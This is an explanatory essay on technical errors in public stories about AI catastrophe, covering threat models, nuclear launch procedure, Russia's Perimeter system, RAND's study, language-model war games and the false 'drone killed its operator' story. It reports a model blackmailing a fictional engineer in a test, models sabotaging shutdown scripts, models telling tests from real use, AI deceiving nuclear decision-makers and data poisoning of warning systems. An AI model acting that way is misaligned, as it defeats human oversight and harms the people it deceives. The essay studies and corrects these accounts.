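# Technical errors in public stories about AI threats, and their effect on policy

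## What makes a story about AI danger technically wrong?

Stories in which artificial intelligence (AI) harms people on a large scale are older than the technology, but in recent years they have moved from fiction into news reports, expert warnings and debates about law. Many of them describe particular machines doing particular things, such as missiles leaving their silos, a power grid failing or a program spreading across the internet. Such a description is technically wrong if it misstates how the machines work, and anyone can check this, whatever they think of the danger as a whole.

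These stories reached an unusually large audience in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic over what he saw as irresponsible development, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Axios published an explainer, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, within about a day. Tom's Guide followed with *How AI 'Could kill us all'* on September 13, Scripps News with Brown's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026) on September 17, and CBS News with *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* on September 27. The Associated Press sent out a list of doomsday scenarios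 on September 23, which ABC News ran as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). By October 1, Claims Journal had run the same list for insurance claims adjusters as *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026).

The list included nuclear war, engineered disease and a planet turned into paper clip factories. Coxon said that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey", while Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, called the arguments "sci-fi". To judge between them, a reader needs the steps that lead from a computer program to a catastrophe, and short lists mostly leave those out.

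### How a model acts on the world

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, and developers usually make one by training it on data instead of writing out its rules. Training produces the model weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that make up the finished model. A computer must load the weights to run the model. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone can then download this "open-weight" model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes in its glossary that anyone can also modify such a model without restriction. Other developers keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send in requests.

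On its own, a model only produces output, which for a chatbot is text, and other software has to act on it. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that it uses to carry out tasks over many steps. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. Agents can create files, act on websites and pass work to other agents, with little or no human oversight.

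The access route is how an AI system would come to act on a machine, network or person outside the computer it runs on. A company may give an agent a password, or the agent may steal one. The route may also run through a person who reads the system's output and follows its suggestions.

An attacker's route differs greatly between targets. An industrial control system is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as turbines, pumps and circuit breakers. Some of these systems have an air gap, meaning no network connection to the outside world, and a story about attacking one of those has to explain how the attacker gets across. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures, sensors and communications by which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use, so it is only partly made up of computers. A botnet is a large set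 of hijacked computers under one operator, and it gives the operator control of only those computers.

### The parts of a threat model

A scenario is a story of how a harm might unfold. It may or may not rest on a threat model, a stated account of who or what could cause the harm, by which steps, with what access and resources, and what stands in the way. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) borrows its standard for scenarios from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. By that standard, a well-formed scenario names the initiating hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the points at which existing barriers may work or fail, and the final harm. Specialists also want detail about the actor. One AI company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*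 (2025), covers both states and other groups and distinguishes high-skill attackers from low-skill ones.

Sources differ on the meaning of "threat". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that "threat modelling" implies a hostile party, and some AI risks have none. The wider sense ("who or what") covers two cases that news stories often treat as one. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with the help of AI. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against the wishes of those responsible for them, who cannot readily stop them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, list loss of control under malfunctions, separately from malicious use, and add a third category for systemic risks such as effects on jobs.

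Most stories can be tested by checking seven parts, as the plot of the Terminator films illustrates. In the series, which James Cameron began with *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer system called Skynet learns that people intend to shut it down and starts a nuclear war to save itself.

| Part | What it has to answer | What the Skynet plot supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who or what causes the harm? | Skynet, a defence computer network |
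| Goal | What is the actor trying to achieve? | Its own survival |
| Access | How does it reach the machines or people it needs? | A line or two: the military connected it to the weapons |
| Capability | What must it be able to do at each step? | A statement that it became intelligent |
| Resources | What computers, electricity, money or helpers does it use? | Automated factories, with no word on what powers them after a nuclear war |
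| Obstacles | What could stop it, and why does that fail? | One failed attempt to switch it off |
| Harm | Who suffers what? | Nuclear war, then a hunt for the survivors |

The story includes the actor, the goal and the harm, which are what people remember. It leaves out almost everything between the decision and the explosions, including who or what passes the order on, which checks the order goes through, and why no crew refuses it.

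The films portray how an AI gains access more accurately than many retellings do. Skynet doesn't need to break into any system because people have already put it in charge. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, described a similar condition in 2025. According to ABC News, they concluded that AI could not at present cause nuclear use because of strict safeguards in command and control, but that this could change if AI models entered the chain of decision or gained unauthorised access. Screenwriters don't have to model threats accurately, but problems arise when someone treats the plot as an account of how a war would begin.

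### Five kinds of error

A technical error is a false or missing step in a scenario that can be checked against how the systems in it work. Five kinds come up often.

1. The wrong access route. Example: a program steals the launch codes over the internet and fires the missiles. In the United States the codes form part of an order, and the order goes to crews who do the launching.
2. A skipped step. Example: an AI system designs a deadly virus, and so an epidemic follows. In the RAND researchers' version, which Claims Journal summarises, someone must also create the pathogen in a laboratory and deliver it to its targets, and it must then spread through large populations in several places.
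3. The wrong bottleneck, which means treating one condition as the thing everything waits for when the real constraint lies elsewhere. Example: the danger begins on the day the machine becomes conscious.
4. The wrong actor. Example: a rogue program wages biological war by itself, in a scenario where the specialists expect people to plan the attack and carry it out.
5. A test or thought experiment reported as an event. Example: "an AI blackmailed an engineer".

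Skipping the steps between a capability and harm is probably the easiest error to make, because a new capability makes headlines and the remaining steps do not. Touzet and colleagues object to the same habit among professionals. They argue that a model's capabilities are a source of risk, and that a high score on a capability test is only one input to a risk estimate, which must also account for the attacker's behaviour, the target and the path to harm.

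The consciousness story has long had critics. In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies advanced AI, criticized it in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He worried that a very capable system would use every available resource to pursue its goal and would destroy people as a side effect, not that a machine would "wake up" and turn malicious. Axios also left consciousness out of the constraints it listed in 2026, which were that an AI system would need to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

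The fourth error is to make a machine the actor in a scenario that was built around people. Researchers who study loss of control don't make this error, because their scenarios are about machines to begin with. The distinction matters for policy because a law meant to stop a terrorist group from getting help with a pathogen looks quite different from one meant to stop a program from escaping its operators.

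VICE's *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong* says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, on learning that it would be replaced, reportedly tried to blackmail "its engineer" with personal secrets. Anthropic's testers had made up the engineer, the company and the emails about his private life to find out what the model would do. VICE mentions experiments just before this, so a careful reader could guess that the blackmail was part of a test. The result is real evidence about how the model behaved under those conditions, but no real person was blackmailed, and the model may behave differently outside a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so a test may also miss dangerous abilities.

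The paper clip factories come from a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in 2003 to show how a harmless-sounding goal could go wrong in a superintelligent machine. The Associated Press correctly labelled it a thought experiment, but it appeared in the same list as nuclear war, and a hurried reader could take it for a prediction about paper clips.

### Errors that reassure

The advice to "just unplug it" also leaves out steps. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong, know which computers are involved, have the authority to switch them off, and accept the loss of whatever else those computers were doing. Switching off is a good answer when a company runs a model only on its own servers and its staff see the problem in time. But an open-weight model may have thousands of copies, held by people who have never met, and nobody can switch them all off from one place.

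VICE also describes experiments by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems, in which some models sabotaged the scripts meant to shut them down. That evidence is relevant but narrower than it sounds, because a model that edits a shutdown script has disabled only a software switch. It would need some other form of access to stop people from cutting its power.

The slogan "It has no body" is wrong about how AI can cause harm. Fraud, blackmail and data theft don't require a body, and Bengio and colleagues record criminals using AI for scams and state-associated groups using it to assist in cyber operations. Physical damage does require some link to physical equipment or to people who will act, but a threat model should identify that link rather than treat it as impossible, as the slogan does.

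Academic writing also contains reassuring errors. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that AI systems are tools without agency, and that talk of their "decisions" shields the companies that build and deploy them. The point about companies is a serious political argument. But Rehak also claims that every existing system, including large language models, is useful only within a specific task area, and that language models can only imitate the form of texts. These technical claims have held up poorly. By February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour.

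The claim about agency is harder to classify, because Rehak defines agency as requiring conscious decision and responsibility. Rehak may well be right on that definition, but this would settle very little about danger, since an AI agent can send a harmful command to a pump whether or not it is conscious. The alarming story in which the machine becomes conscious and the reassuring one in which it never can both wrongly assume that the danger depends on consciousness.

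Rehak also complains that popular narratives about AI leave out acute problems. This is close to the distraction hypothesis, the claim that extreme AI scenarios draw attention away from other AI harms. Not all critics of the industry accept it. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity but thinks the idea may help the movement against the large technology companies.

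### Errors and disputed forecasts

Merchant's rejection is a forecast. Coxon said that almost everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic believes there is a decent chance of their systems killing everybody by the end of the decade, and that belief is also a forecast. Neither is a technical error. Informed people disagree about both, and no engineer can settle either by inspecting a machine.

Insiders use the term p(doom) for their personal estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios collected several: 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave 10% to 20% and said that anyone who produces such a number is "just making a wild guess". The estimates also refer to different outcomes, since some people mean human extinction and others mean the collapse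 of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

Governments have to act before they know whether such forecasts are right. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" because acting early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for proof can leave people exposed. A technical error is easier to deal with, often by calling someone who runs the equipment.

An expert's statement can contain an error, a forecast or both. When Amodei warned in September that within months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, the date was a forecast, but we can already check what a botnet can reach. Experts also tend to know only part of the chain of events. A researcher who trains models knows about their capabilities but may know nothing about missile crews or electrical substations, and an officer who knows the crews may have a two-year-old idea of AI. Guerrero-Saade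 knows cybersecurity and sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, but in the remark quoted by the Associated Press, Guerrero-Saade dismisses warnings without identifying a false step, so the remark is a judgement, much like the warnings themselves. A warning that gives no steps also contains no technical error, but outsiders have nothing in it to check.

An error in one story is also weaker evidence about the general danger than people on either side tend to assume. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines each scenario as a combination of an actor, a target and a type of attack, and its examples alone allow 560 combinations. A false step rules out the story that depends on it, but the others still have to be examined separately.

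Technical statements can also go out of date. RAND qualified its conclusion about nuclear weapons with "at present", and the conclusion holds as long as the safeguards it describes remain in place.

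## Could an AI system launch nuclear weapons?

In the usual story, an AI system steals "the launch codes" or breaks into the network that controls nuclear missiles, then fires the missiles. People who tell this story assume that anyone with the right password can launch a missile from anywhere.

No nuclear power publishes its full launch procedure, but the American one is fairly well documented. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) reconstructs it from public sources by following an imagined Russian first strike from the first alarm to the arming of American weapons. Hays, a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, describes a system built around two competing requirements: the weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never work otherwise.

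### How an American launch order travels

1. **Warning.** Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and large radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain watch the shortest routes over the Arctic. The rules call for independent kinds of sensor to confirm each other. Missiles from another continent may leave 15 to 30 minutes for everything that follows, and missiles from a nearby submarine only a few.
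2. **Conference.** Officers open a series of secure calls. They first assess the warning data, then discuss the attack and the possible responses, and finally oversee the sending of any order. The calls link the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces.
3. **Decision.** The president alone can order nuclear use. A military aide stays close by with the "football", a briefcase that holds war plans and communications equipment. The president confirms his or her identity with codes from a card known as the "biscuit" and picks from a set of prepared options.
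4. **Order.** The Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command turn the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code. They send it by several channels at once, including aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submarines under water.
5. **Crews.** The people who operate the weapons check the message against sealed codes they already hold. Two authorised people have to confirm the order and act on it, and nobody has enough information to complete the critical steps alone.
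6. **Unlocking.** Most American warheads also have permissive action links, electronic locks that block arming until they receive a valid code.

The phrase "launch codes" therefore refers to at least three kinds of code. The codes on the card identify the president, the sealed codes let a crew verify that a message is genuine, and the lock codes allow a warhead to be armed. A program that stole the codes on the card could at most try to impersonate the president, and the officers it had to convince would already be talking to the president's advisers and could see whether any attack was under way.

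A forged emergency action message would be more dangerous, because crews train to carry out valid orders without debating them. The forger would need the right format and encryption, codes that matched the ones in the crews' safes, and a way into the military's transmitters. The crews would still have to launch the weapons. The popular story gets the access route wrong and skips most of these steps, so a better version would have to explain both.

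Some dismissals of the story overcorrect, for example by claiming that no outside signal can launch a missile. According to Hays, crews in E-6B aircraft can send launch commands to land-based missiles if the ground command posts are out of action. People operate that link too, but the military deliberately built it to work remotely.

The age of the equipment will not protect it for much longer either. The Pentagon is replacing analogue components with digital ones, and Hays expects this to create new vulnerabilities to cyberattack. Old equipment has also kept AI out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop where specialists thought much of the American system was too outdated to run AI in operations. They saw this as a chance to set limits on AI before the new equipment arrives.

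### Russia's Perimeter system

The closest thing to a real doomsday machine is Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union put into service in the mid-1980s. Its purpose was to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike killed the leadership in Moscow. Most public knowledge of it comes from former Soviet officers and the writers who interviewed them, notably the journalist David Hoffman in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

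In these accounts, the leadership must activate Perimeter in a crisis. The system then checks for signs of nuclear explosions on home territory and for loss of contact with the military high command. If it detects both, the decision passes to a small crew of duty officers in a deep bunker. The officers can launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered and rejected a version without human operators.

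In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said publicly that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Outsiders do not know how far Russia has modernised it, or whether it now contains any machine learning. The original system used conventional automation. Perimeter is semi-automatic because people switch it on and other people make the final decision. But the people making that decision would be junior officers, cut off from their superiors and relying on sensor readings.

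Perimeter counts against the forecast in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that no government is likely to hand launch decisions to a machine, now or later. Several of the article's reasons are good. Nobody has data from real nuclear wars on which to train a model, and an enemy could try to fool the model with false inputs. Nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance, so armed forces gain less from AI there than in hunting mobile drone launchers. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. The article also argues that political leaders are too vain ever to give up the most important decision of their lives. That is probably right about leaders who expect to be alive to make it, but Soviet planners worried about what would happen if their leaders were dead, and they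 automated a large part of the launch chain.

### What RAND examined

Many of the 2026 doomsday lists draw on *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to. They examined three dangers, including nuclear war.

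The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* sets out the three routes to nuclear use in the study:

- A government deliberately brings AI models into the chain of decision. The researchers treated this as a way AI could cause nuclear use in the near term.
- AI deceives the people who decide. The deception may be "soft", such as messages that persuade leaders a strike is necessary, or "hard", such as manipulated sensor data.
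- An AI system takes control without authorisation, at some future time when safeguards are weak. The researchers expected it to do so through computer networks, not physical access.

The Sociable then makes its own error, which understates the risk. It concludes that a nuclear catastrophe would require people to give an AI system decision-making power, the system to deceive them, and the system to have access to the computers that control the weapons. This treats three separate routes to catastrophe as conditions that must all be met. A system that deceives people into ordering a launch, for example, needs no authority over the weapons.

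Accounts of the study also mix up two findings. One, quoted by The Sociable, is that the researchers found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". Much of the reasoning for this finding concerns the weapons' effects. Vermeer writes that even if AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. The other finding, as ABC News reported it, is that strict safeguards currently stop AI from causing nuclear weapons to be used.

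Only the finding about safeguards answers whether AI could start a nuclear war, and it holds only while AI models have no part in the decision to launch. A war that killed a billion people would not count as extinction in RAND's study, so a headline saying that AI "can't wipe us out with nukes" does not rule out a war on that scale.

### Where specialists see the danger

Specialists in nuclear command mostly worry about what happens before the president decides. A 2018 RAND paper made this case, and the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018) presented it to general readers. The concern was that computers might upset the basic rules of deterrence and lead people to make devastating decisions. RAND (2018) warned that today's nuclear balance depends on several conditions that may not last.

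Some AI is already in the system. Participants in the 2025 workshop said the United States uses "classic" AI, meaning software that follows programmed rules, to combine data from several command centres for early warning. They thought it was probably exploring machine learning too, and could not tell whether it was considering generative models, the kind behind chatbots. A second meeting, in February 2026, brought together more than 60 people from government, industry and research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the eight uses they discussed:

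- weapons research
- monitoring, including early warning
- advice to decision-makers
- planning
- communications
- maintenance
- force management, such as training and logistics
- direction of the forces themselves

Participants thought the risks varied enormously across this list. They saw potentially extreme risks in using AI to support decisions, whereas a model that predicts when an antenna will need repair is very unlikely to start a war. Hays groups the uses in a similar way, with a high-risk group that includes launches without human authorisation, but also crisis advice that people treat as authoritative because they are short of time.

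The specialists are less united on early warning. The 2025 workshop put it among the lower-stakes uses, at least for classic software. But the most famous false alarm of the Cold War came from software with no machine learning.

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more, and ground radar did not confirm the launch, so he reported a malfunction. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov had no button to launch missiles, though some retellings say he refused to press one. His job was to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real, and they would have had only minutes to act on his answer.

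Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very good detector will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system catches every real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. With these invented numbers, about 99 out of 100 alarms would be false. An officer who knew only that the machine was right on 9,999 days out of 10,000 might well conclude that an alarm was almost certainly real.

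AI could help reduce false alarms. Hays reports that developers are exploring its use to tell real launches from space debris and solar reflections, roughly the problem that caused the Soviet satellites' error. But AI could also weaken the cross-check Petrov relied on. If one model combined the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, an error in the model could make two independent sensors appear to agree. As the number of sensors grows, some new satellite networks may also feed the warning system without the strict certification normally required for nuclear command equipment. Hays asks how much weight such data should carry in a decision to wake the president.

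An enemy could also cause the error deliberately, without any launch codes. The 2025 workshop discussed data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from so that it later fails in a way the attacker has chosen. The workshop also raised the problem of states' beliefs about each other. A government that wrongly thinks its rival has connected early warning to automatic launch may act on worst-case assumptions, and Perimeter makes that belief more plausible.

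The effect of AI early warning on decision time is disputed. Supporters hope that faster analysis will give leaders more minutes to think, and Hays accepts that it could if designers get it right. Some workshop participants feared that quick answers from a machine would instead speed up the whole exchange. At the 2026 meeting, one panelist argued that slowness can calm a crisis, because diplomacy between people takes time. AI Frontiers gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when advisers proposed many of the most dangerous American options in the first days and the government later dropped them.

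AI can also shorten the time available for a decision without being part of the command system. AI Frontiers gives the example of manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to evade sensors and may cut that time to less than ten minutes. If AI helped one side find the other's hidden missiles, the other side might feel pressure to use those missiles before losing them.

The last worry is that people will trust the system too much. Workshop participants heard that people often assume a machine's output is more reliable than a person's, and follow its instructions even when they can see reasons not to. Petrov doubted his warning system in 1983, but his successors may find it harder to doubt one that has been right every day of their careers and explains its conclusions in fluent prose.

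### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test what advice such systems might give by having them play war games. Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* describes an early set of games in which five older models faced crises resembling Russia's invasion of Ukraine or a Chinese threat to Taiwan. Almost all of the models tended to escalate, in some cases as far as nuclear weapons.

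In the best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and announced an intention. Each then chose an action without seeing the opponent's choice, and the action didn't have to match the announced intention. The 30 options, described in words, ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only the affected player knew about the replacement. Twelve of the games had a stated deadline.

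The table gives the share of games in which each model reached at least the level shown. Tactical weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield, and strategic strikes are larger attacks on an enemy's homeland.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

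The percentages make the sample look larger than it is. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so the 14% for GPT-5.2 is two cases and the 7% for Gemini is one. In both GPT-5.2 cases, the model had chosen a less extreme action, and the simulated accident escalated it to all-out war. Gemini's case was the only one in which a model deliberately chose all-out war.

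Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne notes that the deadlines came as part of particular scenarios, so the study can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

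Newspapers and commentators reduced Payne's results to a single figure. AI Frontiers wrote that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". Payne reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games. Signalling covers alerts, posturing and demonstrations, and doesn't require anyone to use a weapon. The figure is also a share of games, which lasted almost 16 turns on average, whereas "95% of the time" sounds like a share of decisions.

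The *New York Post* claimed in a headline that the models were more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. AI Frontiers also calls this headline accurate, but Payne's tournament had no human players. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), whose work Payne summarises, did compare models with national security experts in a US–China crisis. They found the models significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

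None of this is evidence that a model could launch nuclear weapons. In Payne's games, the model launched a nuclear strike by choosing it from a menu. The software supplied the access, authority and obedient crews that a real system would lack, so the games didn't show how a model could get them.

The games also reward aggression to some extent, since each one ended with a winner and some of the prompts pushed the players to act. In one game Claude justified an attack on the grounds that, in the scenario, the opportunity might not come again. Payne had told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable, so some of the erratic play came from the script. The models may also behave differently when they have reason to think a war is real.

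The studies are relevant to what might happen if officials asked a model for advice. A model that looks cautious in one test may recommend nuclear strikes once the prompt includes a deadline, and real nuclear crises have deadlines. Testers who left out time pressure would have missed this in GPT-5.2. The lack of concessions is probably more worrying than the strikes, because an adviser that never suggests backing down leaves out the option leaders most need to consider. How much that would matter depends on how leaders used the advice, which a tournament between models cannot measure.

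### Human control of the final order

Governments usually respond to these concerns by promising that a human will always make the decision. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees growing international agreement on this point, including between the presidents of the United States and China. The promise is valuable because it rules out a machine giving the order itself, but some risk remains.

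Petrov's alarm occurred in a system under full human control. A less sceptical officer could have reported it as genuine, and humans would still have made every later decision. People were also in charge in 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which had an advanced computerised combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Hays cites that disaster as a warning about shortening decision time until real deliberation becomes impossible.

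AI could also change which humans are in control. Software that reroutes communications during an attack could accidentally cut out key decision-makers, which Hays lists as a medium risk. Authority would then pass to whoever remained connected. A human would still be in the loop, but not the one designated by law. Software that sorts incoming reports could have a similar effect on a president who remained connected, because it would determine which reports the president saw first.

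Human judgement does give real protection, and people sometimes disbelieved their instruments during the Cold War. In November 1979, a training tape caused American warning screens to show a false Soviet attack. Officials held a threat assessment conference, and the alert went no further. That check worked because the officials had other sources of information and time to consult them. A person with two minutes and a single screen that already shows a recommendation provides much less protection.

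Some specialists therefore want requirements that go beyond the presence of a person. Hays warns that nominal oversight often collapses under time pressure. He wants displays that show several possible courses of action and their drawbacks, so that leaders can weigh them, and independent teams that try to fool the software before anyone relies on it. An article in War on the Rocks proposes that states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch and apply it to the whole system, whether or not a person gives the order. This probability would be hard to estimate because an accidental launch has never happened, but it would at least include errors that reach the president through a human chain of command.

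## Could an AI system get control of armed drones, robots or human helpers?

Far fewer people stand between the software and the weapon in an armed drone than in a nuclear launch, so a story about a drone attacking its own side sounds more believable than one about stolen launch codes. The best-known drone story of this kind, which spread in June 2023, described an event that never happened.

### The drone that "killed its operator"

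On May 23 and 24, 2023, the Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body, held a conference on air combat in London. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke there. The society then published a long report, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* by Robinson and Bridgewater (2023). Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* points out that the passage on Hamilton's talk was titled "Is Skynet here already?"

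Willison (2023) preserves the original wording, which described "one simulated test" in which a drone had the job of destroying anti-aircraft missile sites and a human operator gave the final "go" or "no-go". Training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, so it came to treat the operator's refusals as an obstacle and attacked the operator. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* quotes the continuation, in which the trainers took points away for killing the operator and the drone began destroying the communication tower instead.

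On June 1, DroneXL (2023) reported that this had occurred "in a recent US military simulation". The Air Force denied it. Spokesperson Ann Stefanek called it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation", and Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and that the idea came from outside the military.

The correction reached the specialist press quickly. The society amended its report, the military news site Task & Purpose updated its story on June 2, and Aviacionline reported the denial. But the original version also stayed online. In a copy of the Task & Purpose story on the forum SemiWiki, the denial appears directly above a sentence in which the drone still turns on its operator. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue*, which describes the episode as a test, was still online in June 2026. These articles are too few to estimate how many readers saw only the false version, but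 anyone searching for the story years later could still find it.

The story is sound as a thought experiment, because some AI systems learn by trial and error from a score and can find ways to raise it that their designers never wanted. But the plot also depends on two conditions that are missing from the retellings. The simulation would have to include the operator as something the drone could attack, and the drone would have to be free to fire unless someone told it not to. If it needed approval before each shot, killing the operator would stop it from earning points. Engineers decide whether a drone can fire without approval, and they have reasons to allow it on a battlefield where radio jamming is widespread.

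### What autonomy in a weapon means

A weapon can be autonomous in navigating, recognising targets, or deciding to fire. A drone that flies itself to a map position and waits for orders is autonomous only in navigation. Most of the political argument is about the decision to fire.

The Pentagon defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", where "engage" means attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains the common shorthand: the human is "out of the loop" if the weapon picks and attacks targets alone, "on the loop" if an operator watches and can stop it, and "in the loop" if the weapon is semi-autonomous.

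Such weapons are older than most people assume. In Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Michael Horowitz, a professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on them, Horowitz says that around 40 militaries have deployed autonomous systems since the early 1980s. Horowitz's examples show how the work divides between people and machines:

| Weapon | What a person does | What the machine does |
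|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on ships | Switches on the automatic mode when too many missiles approach | Picks out the incoming missiles and shoots at them |
| Missile that seeks out radars | Judges that an enemy radar is a lawful target and launches | Turns on its sensor in flight, finds a radar and hits it |
| Loitering munition with image recognition | Launches it towards an area | Searches for, say, a Russian tank, and attacks when it finds a match |
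| Some Ukrainian attack drones | Steers until jamming cuts the link | Flies the last kilometre and hits the target |

Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* notes that a single gun system for shooting down rockets can fit several of the official definitions, depending on the mode its crew selects. It also quotes Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former fighter pilot, who complains of "a lack of technical literacy and emotional rhetoric" in the debate and blames media and activist groups that profit from fear.

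Some of the errors come from inside the military and make the rules sound stricter than they are. In April 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said that a human must take part in any decision to use lethal force against another human, and that he thought this was well within current policy. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the policy, Directive 3000.09, contains no such requirement. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons either. Horowitz recalls in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots in the basement, while many people who worked there believed autonomous weapons were prohibited.

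The directive mainly governs how the military develops and approves these weapons. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, describes the January 2023 version as the first major update since 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. Separate rules on the use of force require commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to keep the harm proportionate. Horowitz regards those rules, which apply equally to a bow and arrow, as the real source of human involvement.

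The policy is also changing. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that a January Pentagon memo on AI apparently dropped a requirement about operators' ability to exercise human judgement. By July, a presidential memorandum had ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

### What specialists fear from armed machines

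Any of the weapons in the table could kill the wrong people without rebelling. A radar-seeking missile checks for a radar signal, but as Horowitz says, the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital. Software that recognises tanks can misread a vehicle unlike anything in its training data. Horowitz still thinks guided weapons have generally reduced civilian deaths, because militaries used to bomb whole areas instead.

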